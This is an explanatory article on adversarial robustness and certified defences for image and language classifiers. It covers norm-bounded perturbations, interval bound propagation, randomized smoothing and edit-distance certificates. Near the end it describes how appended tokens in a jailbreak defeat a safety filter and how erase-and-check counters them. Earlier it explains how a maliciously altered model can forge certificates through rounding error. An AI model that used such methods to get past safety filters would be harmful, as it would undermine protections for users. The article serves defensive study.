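# Formal and human-judged threat models in adversarial robustness, and what each result certifies

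## The parts of a robustness claim

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Such an input is called an adversarial example. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines it by the attacker's intention to cause a mistake, so a failed attempt still counts. The field began with image classifiers and has since moved largely to language models. Its evidence ranges from mathematical proofs to contests and organised attempts at attack, and one kind of result often cannot replace another.

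A robustness claim depends on its threat model, which specifies what an attacker may do and what counts as a successful attack. In a formal threat model, the allowed inputs and the attacker's success both have mathematical definitions, so a computer can check them. In a human-judged threat model, people decide whether an input is valid or an output is unacceptable.

The best-known image example is from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed every pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, up or down, which is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference between them. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints both pictures with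 these figures.

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) gives a harmless example from language models. The experimenters appended short, irrelevant remarks to math problems and gave them to models trained to reason step by step. An eight-word remark about how much cats sleep more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Anyone can see the added text, but it doesn't change the correct answer, just as the panda stays a panda, so the experimenters can mark the model wrong without asking anybody.

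### Measuring the size of a change

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. An attack replaces the list $x$ with another list $x'$, and an $L_p$ norm measures how far apart the two lie:

$$\|x-x'\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |x_i-x'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three distance measures in common use. $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed. $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel, however many others changed.

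If an attacker changes a three-pixel image from brightness values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.7), the pixels change by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The $L_0$ distance between the images is 2, the $L_2$ distance is √(0.01 + 0.04), or about 0.22, and the $L_\infty$ distance is 0.2. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance, usually written ε, of a given input. The altered image lies inside the $L_2$ ball of radius 0.25 around the original but outside the $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1, so only a guarantee for the $L_2$ ball covers it.

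Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. Goodfellow gives an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A certain 4 and a certain 9 are only 2.83 apart in $L_2$, while random noise that leaves a 4 clearly recognisable moves it by 4.8. In $L_\infty$, the noise moves the 4 by 0.3, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits (excluding 1s, many of which look like 7s).

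For text, researchers use the edit distance $d(s,t)$, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns $s$ into $t$, counted in characters or words. The condition $d(s,t)\le k$ replaces the norm ball. Edit distance tracks meaning no better than pixel distance tracks appearance. "Now safe" and "not safe" differ by one character but have opposite meanings, while the remark about cats adds eight words to a mathematics problem without changing its answer.

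### Robust error

A classifier's ordinary error rate is the share of inputs it gets wrong when the inputs come at random from some distribution $D$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $S$ for the set of allowed changes, and $L$ for the loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. $\rho$ is the average, over images $x$ with correct labels $y$, of the largest loss that any allowed change $\delta$ can cause. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $\rho$ is the robust error, the share of images that have at least one misclassified point in their ball.

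Suppose a model labels nine of ten test images correctly, and four of those nine have a misclassified point within ε. The ordinary error is 10%, and the robust error is 50% because it counts those four images plus the one the model already got wrong.

The maximum over nearby points can be very different from what random sampling finds. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added random noise to digits until people could hardly read them, and about half still got the right label. Their adversarial changes were roughly a sixteenth as large, but none of the altered digits got the right label. Random sampling around an image is therefore a poor way to learn whether a misclassified point exists nearby.

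It also makes robust error hard to compute. An attack program searches the ball for a bad point and may miss it, so the error it finds is only a lower bound on the true robust error. A proof that certain balls contain no bad point gives an upper bound. Mądry and colleagues report that their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against an attack with full access to the network, so its robust error on those images is at least 54%. The formula also assumes that $y$ remains the correct label everywhere in the ball, which no computation on the model can confirm.

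### Four things to ask of any claim

A robustness claim has four parts: the set of inputs it covers, the criterion of failure, the strength of the statement, and the assumptions behind it.

Robustness claims have three levels of strength, depending on the evidence. A proof can show that no failure exists in the set. Random sampling can show that failures are rarer than a stated rate, but only for inputs drawn the same way as the sample. A search that finds no failure shows only that nobody found one, and its value as evidence depends on how good the search was at finding failures. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested the attack programs of the time on language-model cases known to have a failing input, and the programs did not find it.

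The table lists one formal claim and one human-judged claim. The formal claim is a certificate, a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. The human-judged claim comes from a contest that Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. A model in this contest must tell birds from bicycles and may abstain when unsure.

| | Certificate for one image $x$ | Bird-or-bicycle contest |
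|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Every $x'$ with $\|x-x'\|_2\le r$ | Any image that all the judges call plainly a bird or plainly a bicycle |
| Criterion of failure | The predicted class differs from the one predicted for $x$ | The model gives the other label without abstaining |
| Strength | No failure exists | Nobody found a failure in 90 days |
| Assumptions | The attacker stays within $r$; the proof fits the model in use | The judges are right; capable attackers tried hard |

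Some certificates hold only with high probability, such as those from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

No entry in the certificate column refers to the correct label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) emphasize this in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, so a wrong prediction can have one as easily as a right one. They imagine a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is useless even though every input gets a certificate. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate of a given size.

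Brown and colleagues want models that never make a confident mistake. Saying that a model meets this goal means claiming that no failure exists, but surviving the contest for ninety days would support only the weakest of the three grades. The contest does, however, cover inputs far outside any norm ball.

Whether a threat model limits the attacker's inputs is a separate choice from whether it uses a mathematical criterion or human judges to decide what counts as failure. Carlini and colleagues let the attacker write anything in the user's messages, and define failure by a function, isToxic, that checks the model's output for words on a list. An input $X$ succeeds if isToxic(Gen($X$)) is true, where Gen($X$) is the text the model generates. For a model whose output is random, they suggest asking whether the probability of this exceeds some ε. By the definitions above, this is a formal threat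 model, even though it doesn't limit what the attacker may write. They call their definition of toxicity extremely simplistic and chose it because a program can apply it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that early work on jailbreaks (inputs that get a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse) relied on similar word matching. This method counts a listed word inside a harmless quotation as a failure and misses dangerous advice in polite language.

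A robustness claim can also do the reverse and define the inputs exactly while leaving failure to human judgment. For example, an evaluator could permit at most five word changes to a medical question and have doctors check the answers for anything unacceptable.

### Why small changes became the standard problem

The panda result began as a puzzle about neural networks, with no attacker in mind. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of the image file, which led them to the $L_\infty$ norm. Staying close to labelled images was also practical, because a point close enough to a labelled image can take the same label, whereas arbitrary images need human labelling, which is slow and expensive. Goodfellow later called this a "toy game" for basic research. He also said that, contrary to a common misreading, researchers should make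 ε as large as they can while the label still holds, and would test on every possible image if they could label them all.

One problem, easy to state but very hard to solve, came to dominate research on defences. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found well over fifty recent defence papers that used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε. By then, attacks had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. In 2025, Rando and colleagues still described the problem as largely unsolved, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) returns to it.

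Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers seldom face this limit. They sort attackers by what they may submit. The most constrained must make a change that nobody can detect. Others must only preserve the content of a given image, avoid looking suspicious, or deliver a payload such as an advertisement. The least constrained may submit anything. The paper gives real examples of attackers under the looser rules. A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the picture obviously, since his viewers are on his side. A spammer composes an image from scratch, and the thief of a phone with face recognition can hold anything up to the camera. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a compelling real example that requires an undetectable change and found none. The literature's favourite example was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. They point out that a vandal can knock the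 sign over instead.

They supported this with a small experiment on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3. They reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only background pixels, which left the digit clear to any reader. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an input that the model gets wrong. Many defences raise the ordinary error rate, which makes them more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended model.

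Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, included a partial dissent in it. He argues that benchmark test sets do not resemble deployment either, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, however small a part of the input space they fill. He also defends small-norm research as basic science that may prove useful later. Rando and colleagues treat resistance inside the norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, which seems a fair reading of the dispute. The proofs remain valid under this objection, which is that an attacker may use inputs outside the set they cover.

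### Catastrophic failure and average accuracy

A catastrophic failure is an output or action so harmful that a single occurrence in deployment is unacceptable. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system is confident that nobody is in front of the car when somebody is. Carlini and colleagues mention a more extreme case. Some alignment researchers believe sufficiently advanced language models could threaten humanity's existence, and if they are right, one successful attack on such a model would be devastating.

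Average accuracy is a poor guide to failures of this kind. It counts a fatal error the same as a trivial one. It also reveals little about the total number of errors, since a system that is right 99.9999% of the time will still be wrong about ten times in ten million uses. And it assumes that inputs arrive at random, whereas Goodfellow points out that an attacker can search for one input that causes a mistake and send it repeatedly. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work on an artificial high-dimensional dataset where an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below one in a hundred million.

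Robust error is a better measure because it is measured at the worst point around each image, but it is still an average over images. A robust error of 1% means that one starting image in a hundred can be perturbed into a failure, and an attacker who may choose the starting image needs only one such image.

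## Proofs that small image changes cannot alter a prediction

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of a thorough attack that missed a misclassified image. A standard attack tried to make a small network misclassify a handwritten 8 by changing each pixel by at most 0.1. It ran for 200 steps from each of ten random starts, but the network still classified the image as an 8. An exhaustive search of all images within the same limit then found one that the network classified as a 2.

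A certificate replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof that none exist within a given ball around the image. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that deciding whether the predicted class changes anywhere inside a ball is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Most certificates therefore come from conservative methods, which either prove that the prediction is constant across the ball or return no answer, sometimes even when the prediction is constant.

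### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in a network's calculation with a range that is sure to contain it. A typical network alternates between forming weighted sums of its inputs and applying a simple function to each sum, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Gowal and colleagues give a rule for each operation. If the inputs to a layer have ranges with midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the ranges of the weighted sums have midpoints $W\mu+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$. Here $W$ contains the weights, $|W|$ their absolute values, and $b$ the constants the layer adds. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

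In a small example, an image has two pixels, with brightness $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.3$, and the network has two neurons. One computes the "cat" score, ReLU($x_1+x_2$), and the other computes the "dog" score, ReLU($x_1-x_2$). The cat score is 0.8 and the dog score is 0.2, so the network predicts "cat". The table shows the range of possible values at each step of the network when an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε.

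| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| $x_1-x_2$ | 0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Cat score, after ReLU | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Dog score, after ReLU | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Certificate | Yes | No |

At ε = 0.1, the lowest possible cat score (0.6) is above the highest possible dog score (0.4), so no allowed change can switch the prediction from cat to dog. At ε = 0.2, the ranges overlap, so the method returns no certificate.

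The prediction is nevertheless safe at 0.2. The dog score is highest at $x_1=0.7$ and the cat score is lowest at $x_1=0.3$, so no single image produces both. Interval arithmetic computes each score's range separately and doesn't account for both scores depending on the same pixel. This network predicts "cat" for every ε below 0.3, but the method can prove it only for ε below 0.15.

In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer, and the final ranges are often too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues trained the network to have narrower ranges. At each training step they computed the worst-case scores, with the correct class at the bottom of its range and every other class at the top, and penalised the network if those scores gave the wrong answer. They began with ε = 0 and raised it slowly, and the ranges gradually became narrow. Computing the ranges takes about as much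 computation as running the network twice, so it is practical to do throughout training.

Networks trained with tighter bounds on the scores perform worse than those trained with looser ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation from earlier work, that tighter bounds make the penalty change abruptly during training and harder to minimise. The leading interval-based methods now combine the worst-case penalty with training on attacked images, and a slower verifier then checks the finished network. Kaulen and colleagues allowed their verifier 1,000 seconds per image, and checking one method's networks on CIFAR-10 took 1,311 hours in total. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged.

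### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the network's layers. It applies to a smoothed classifier $g$, which can be built from any classifier $f$. For an image $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to return when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

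Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the winning class, and $p_B$ the probability that it gives the runner-up. Then $g$ returns the same class for every image closer to $x$ than the $L_2$ distance

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

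The reasoning is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud around it, and $f$ labels 99% of that cloud A. An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud, but the old and new clouds still overlap heavily if δ is small compared with σ. The proof has to allow for the worst place where $f$ could have put its B region. That place is the far edge of the cloud in the direction of the attacker's move, behind a flat boundary at right angles to it. Even then, the share of the new cloud that $f$ labels A is

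$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. With the numbers above, a move of 0.5 leaves class A with at least 91% of the vote, and a move of 1.0 leaves it with at least 63%. At 1.16 the share reaches one half and the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can get a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. For any move beyond $R$, some classifier has the same two probabilities and changes its answer.

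Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most likely class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often the network predicted it. From the count they calculated a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and used one minus that bound for $p_B$. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being false.

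The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the data support only a lower bound of 0.99993 on $p_A$, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but also obscures more of the image, so the classifier makes more mistakes. Sampling is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 images takes over 1,500 hours of processor time, and proposes training a second network to predict the result of the vote.

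A deployed system would take fewer samples. With 100 copies per image, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause an abstention without leaving the certified ball, by moving an image to where the two leading classes are almost tied. The certificate rules out a different answer within the ball, but the classifier can still abstain.

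### What fits inside the radius

These distances assume pixel values between 0 and 1. Turning one colour pixel from black to white changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, an $L_2$ change of √3, or about 1.73. The certificate of radius 1.16 is too small to cover this change. Covering it at the same noise level would require $p_A$ above 0.9997.

Tiny changes to many pixels can also add up to more than the radius. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and changing each by one brightness step out of 255 produces a change with an $L_2$ size of about 1.52. The change that switched the prediction from panda to gibbon was roughly this large, so a radius of 1.16 would not have covered it either.

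According to Cullen and colleagues, an $L_2$ certificate of radius $R$ for an image with $d$ values guarantees a radius of only $R/\sqrt{d}$ against an attacker who measures distance in $L_\infty$. Here that radius is 0.003, about three-quarters of one brightness step. They add that such certificates are unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted image.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

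The table gives certified accuracies for three versions of randomized smoothing. The 2019 figures come from Cohen and colleagues. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) obtained the 2022 figures in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by first cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. This let them use a standard classifier that had not been trained on noisy images, though they also fine-tuned it for the CIFAR-10 results shown here. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the cleaning step sometimes distorts the image, so they trained the classifier on the distortions that most harmed its predictions.

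| Data set and $L_2$ radius | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% | 79.3% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 65.5% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 35.5% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 29% |

The 2025 CIFAR-10 results are lower at small radii partly because Hedayatnia and colleagues used a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues did, whose classifier was pretrained on a much larger collection of images.

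The 2025 ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, compared with 1,000 in 2022. With 100 images, a result of 74% is compatible with a true value from about 65% to 82%, so it does not establish an improvement over 71.1%. The evidence for progress is better at radius 3.0, but a fine-tuned version of the 2022 method reached 22% there when Hedayatnia and colleagues ran it, so their own contribution is seven of the 100 images.

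Networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant also provide certificates on ImageNet, without sampling. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving its input by a distance $t$ never moves its output by more than $Kt$. If the sign of a score decides between two classes, a score of 0.6 cannot change sign until the input has moved by at least $0.6/K$, so $0.6/K$ is a certified radius. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid $K$ for the whole network, but for an ordinary network the product is usually far too large to give a useful radius. Designers therefore build layers whose constant is at most 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of these designs, which provide a certificate from a single run of the network.

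*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach up to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, its best model reached a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an $L_2$ radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 41.2% at 0.14. At a radius of 1.0 it was 22.4%, compared with 64% for smoothing, and the model's ordinary accuracy was 41%, compared with 79%. At that radius, removing smoothing's small chance of a false certificate still lowers accuracy substantially.

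Progress in the $L_\infty$ norm has been slower. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 22% to 32% for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. They also certified 6% accuracy at 1/255 on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. In 2026 Kaulen and colleagues retuned old and new interval-based methods and found only marginal improvement at 8/255 since the 2018 work. Lipschitz-based methods now lead at that radius, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

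Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose training settings based on test set results. When the team chose settings using separate images instead, results on CIFAR-10 were consistently worse. Each proof remains valid, but the published averages overstate what the methods would achieve on new images.

### Certificates for wrong predictions

Wrong predictions can have certificates too, so Cullen and colleagues object to the common description of a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Their example is a classifier that assigns the same class a probability of 0.75 whatever the image. With two classes and σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image, including pure static, a valid certificate with a radius of 0.34.

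An attacked image can also be certified. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a panda so much that the classifier labels 99% of its noisy copies "gibbon". The system then certifies "gibbon" within a radius of 1.16. The proof is sound, because no image within that radius of the altered photograph gets a different label. But the nearest different label may be "panda", in which case the radius is a lower bound on the distance back to the correct label.

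If the original photograph also had a certified radius of 1.16, the attacker must have moved it by at least 2.3, since two certified balls with different classes cannot overlap. The system cannot check this because it never receives the original.

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so a constant classifier, which always predicts the same class, would score only 10% on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common. A certified accuracy of 64% at radius 1.0 means that, for 64% of the test images, no change within that distance can cause a misclassification. This assumes that the original label stays correct for every image within that distance, which researchers have tested by asking people to relabel images. If images in deployment resemble the test images, a similar share of them should be safe from changes of the same size.

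This reply works for the average but not for a single image in deployment. Computing certified accuracy requires the correct label for every image, and a classifier is deployed to label images whose correct labels are unknown. When a new image receives a certificate, the operator cannot tell whether it belongs with the 64% or with the misclassified images that also have certificates.

A certificate does help if the operator can assume a limit on how far an attacker can move an image. Suppose that limit is 1.0 and the received image has a certified radius of 1.16. Then the original lies inside the certified ball, so the attack did not change the predicted class. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but note that the prediction may still be wrong, since the classifier may have misclassified the original too. The operator also cannot tell from the received image whether the attacker stayed within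 the limit.

They also argue that certificates can make a system less secure. An attacker who sees the radius learns the minimum distance to a change of class and can skip searching any closer, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also expect the word "guarantee" to make organisations neglect other protections. They support this with an analogy to privacy guarantees rather than a study of people who use certificates, so the worry is plausible but not demonstrated. Their claim that only a missing certificate gives reliable information seems too strong, because the two-neuron network above had no certificate at ε = 0.2 even though its prediction was safe.

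### Proofs in real numbers, programs in rounded ones

Most of these proofs treat the network as a calculation with real numbers. Computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, found only a few papers that accounted for this.

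Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can produce false certificates. They found inputs that contradicted an exact verifier's results for an existing network. They also constructed a network that made a conservative verifier give wrong results.

It was less clear whether rounding could also invalidate Lipschitz certificates, since they usually understate the true radius and that margin might absorb the error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It found false certificates for three ordinary image models, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search around the certified test images found none at the radii researchers normally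 use, between 0.14 and 0.3.

Murray then considered an attacker who supplies an altered model. The model added a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and removed the effect at the output. The two steps almost cancel in real arithmetic and the certificates stay the same, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors about a million times their usual size.

On MNIST digits, the altered model was 98.33% accurate, against 98.40% for the original, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image inside the certified ball that the model classified differently. The same alteration produced at least 204 false certificates on a set of clothing images and at least 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of all certificates there. A model downloaded from an untrusted source could have this problem without its accuracy or certificates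 looking unusual.

Murray's remedy calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs anywhere in the ball, and issues a certificate only if the winning class's lead also exceeds that amount. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had shown to be false, and took only milliseconds per image. It approved slightly fewer images on most models and noticeably fewer on CIFAR-10, though extra measurements before deployment recovered most of that loss. Its theory has a machine-checked proof, but the separate Python program that issues the certificates does not.

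## Proofs that a limited number of text edits cannot alter a prediction

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An edit budget therefore allows only a finite number of texts, and in principle a computer could check every one. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of texts reachable by one or two substitutions is

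$$20\times 49{,}999+\binom{20}{2}\times 49{,}999^2\approx 4.75\times 10^{11}$$

Checking every text that two substitutions can produce would take about 15 years at a thousand texts per second. Allowing a third substitution multiplies the number of texts by about 300,000. A useful certificate has to cover all of these texts without running the model on each one.

A certificate for two edits can cover a change that reverses a sentence's meaning but not a paraphrase that preserves it. If each word counts as one token, the sentence "The doctor said that it is definitely safe to take these two tablets together with a small glass of milk" has 20 tokens, and replacing "definitely" with "not" reverses its meaning in one edit. If the budget includes insertions, an attacker can add "not" and keep every original word. The paraphrase "My physician confirmed I can swallow both pills at once if I drink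 some milk" means much the same as the original, but almost every word is different.

A certificate can guarantee a wrong label when a single edit reverses a sentence's meaning. If a classifier correctly labels the original "safe" and has a certificate for one edit, it must also label the reversed sentence "safe". Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) make this point in *RS-Del* with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word.

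### Lists of allowed synonyms

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, addressed edits that reverse a text's correct label by restricting which words the attacker may use. Each word in a text has a list of at most eight similar words, and the attacker may replace every word at once, but only from its list. Under this rule, the median IMDB film review had 10³¹ permitted versions. The lists came from an earlier attack study, in which people had judged that such substitutions kept the original label. The proof takes the lists, and the human judgment behind them, as given.

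The proof uses interval bound propagation, the method that Gowal and colleagues applied to images. A network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so Jia and colleagues used the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the allowed words. If "good", "fine" and "great" had the vectors (0.8, 0.1), (0.5, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.3), the box would run from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first number and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. The method then carries these ranges through the network's later layers, as it does with ranges of pixel values. Most points in the box correspond to no word, so the bounds are looser than necessary. It was essential to train the network to adjust its word vectors so that the boxes fit more closely.

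The best network provably classified every permitted version correctly for 74.2% of 1,000 IMDB reviews. A search for bad substitutions reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so the true figure is between the two. The same search reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design to 7.9%. An ordinary network changed its prediction for one review when "found" was replaced with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than". Making the network certifiably robust lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the certified figure was 72.7%, with substitutions allowed in only one of the two sentences.

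The certificate allows only one replacement per word, from a list fixed by the original text, because chains of similar words can connect words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues tried grouping words for a simpler defence, which would give all similar words the same vector so that swapping them could not change the prediction. Linking each word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, put 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

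*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, from the same year, applied the same kind of bounds to character substitutions as well as synonyms. Neither approach suits deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals become too wide to use on BERT, a standard language model of the time. Its smoothing-based method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions. *S-GBT* (2026) continues the work on such certificates.

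### Smoothing by random deletion

RS-Del gives a guarantee for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, without limiting the edits to a list of allowed words. It adapts randomized smoothing by deleting tokens from copies of the input instead of adding noise. It deletes each token in a copy independently with probability $p$, and a classifier labels what remains.

It may seem odd that deletion alone protects against all three kinds of edit. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ tokens. With probability $p^r$, random deletion removes all $r$ of the replacements, and the remaining text could just as well have come from the original. The attacker can influence only the other $1-p^r$ of the copies. If the winning class had a share $\mu$ of the vote on the original, it therefore keeps at least

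$$\mu-1+p^r$$

on the altered text. Huang and colleagues prove that this bound also holds for any mixture of $r$ edits. Their proof compares the two texts through their longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order. With two classes, the prediction is safe as long as the bound is at least one half. If $\mu$ = 0.99 and $p$ = 0.9, that allows six edits.

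Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because $p^r$ alone must be at least one half. The table compares this maximum radius with the median radius that Huang and colleagues certified for a malware detector that reads a program as a sequence of bytes.

| Share of bytes deleted | Largest possible radius | Median certified radius | Accuracy on unaltered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes | 97.1% |
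| 97% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 bytes | 137 bytes | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 bytes | 688 bytes | 83.7% |

The medians are almost at their maximum possible values, so a better classifier could hardly increase them. Certified accuracy was 91% against up to 128 byte edits. Ordinary accuracy fell more on a second collection of programs, from 98.9% to 86.9% at a 99% deletion rate. As with images, these certificates hold only with high confidence.

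This method suits programs because they are long. Half a percent of a 250,000-byte file is still 1,250 bytes, which can be enough to recognise malware. To certify two edits to a 20-token prompt, the method would have to delete at least 71% of the tokens and classify the prompt from the six or so that remain.

Later work has adapted the method to natural language. *CERT-ED* (2024) applied it to text classification and outperformed an earlier word-masking method on four of five datasets. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses the original bound. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes LipsLev, an alternative that does not use sampling. LipsLev classifiers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in edit distance.

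### Erase-and-check

Certificates for language-model safety address a different kind of attack, in which the attacker adds text to a harmful request so that a safety system no longer recognises it as harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that labels each prompt harmful or safe. In one of the paper's experiments, an automated attack reduced a filter's detection rate from 100% to zero by adding 12 tokens.

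The erase-and-check defence runs a safety filter on the prompt and on many shortened versions of it. If the filter flags any of them, the defence labels the whole prompt harmful. Suppose an attacker appends six tokens to a harmful request, and the defence erases up to ten tokens from the end, one at a time. The sixth shortened version is the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the attack fails, whichever six tokens the attacker chose.

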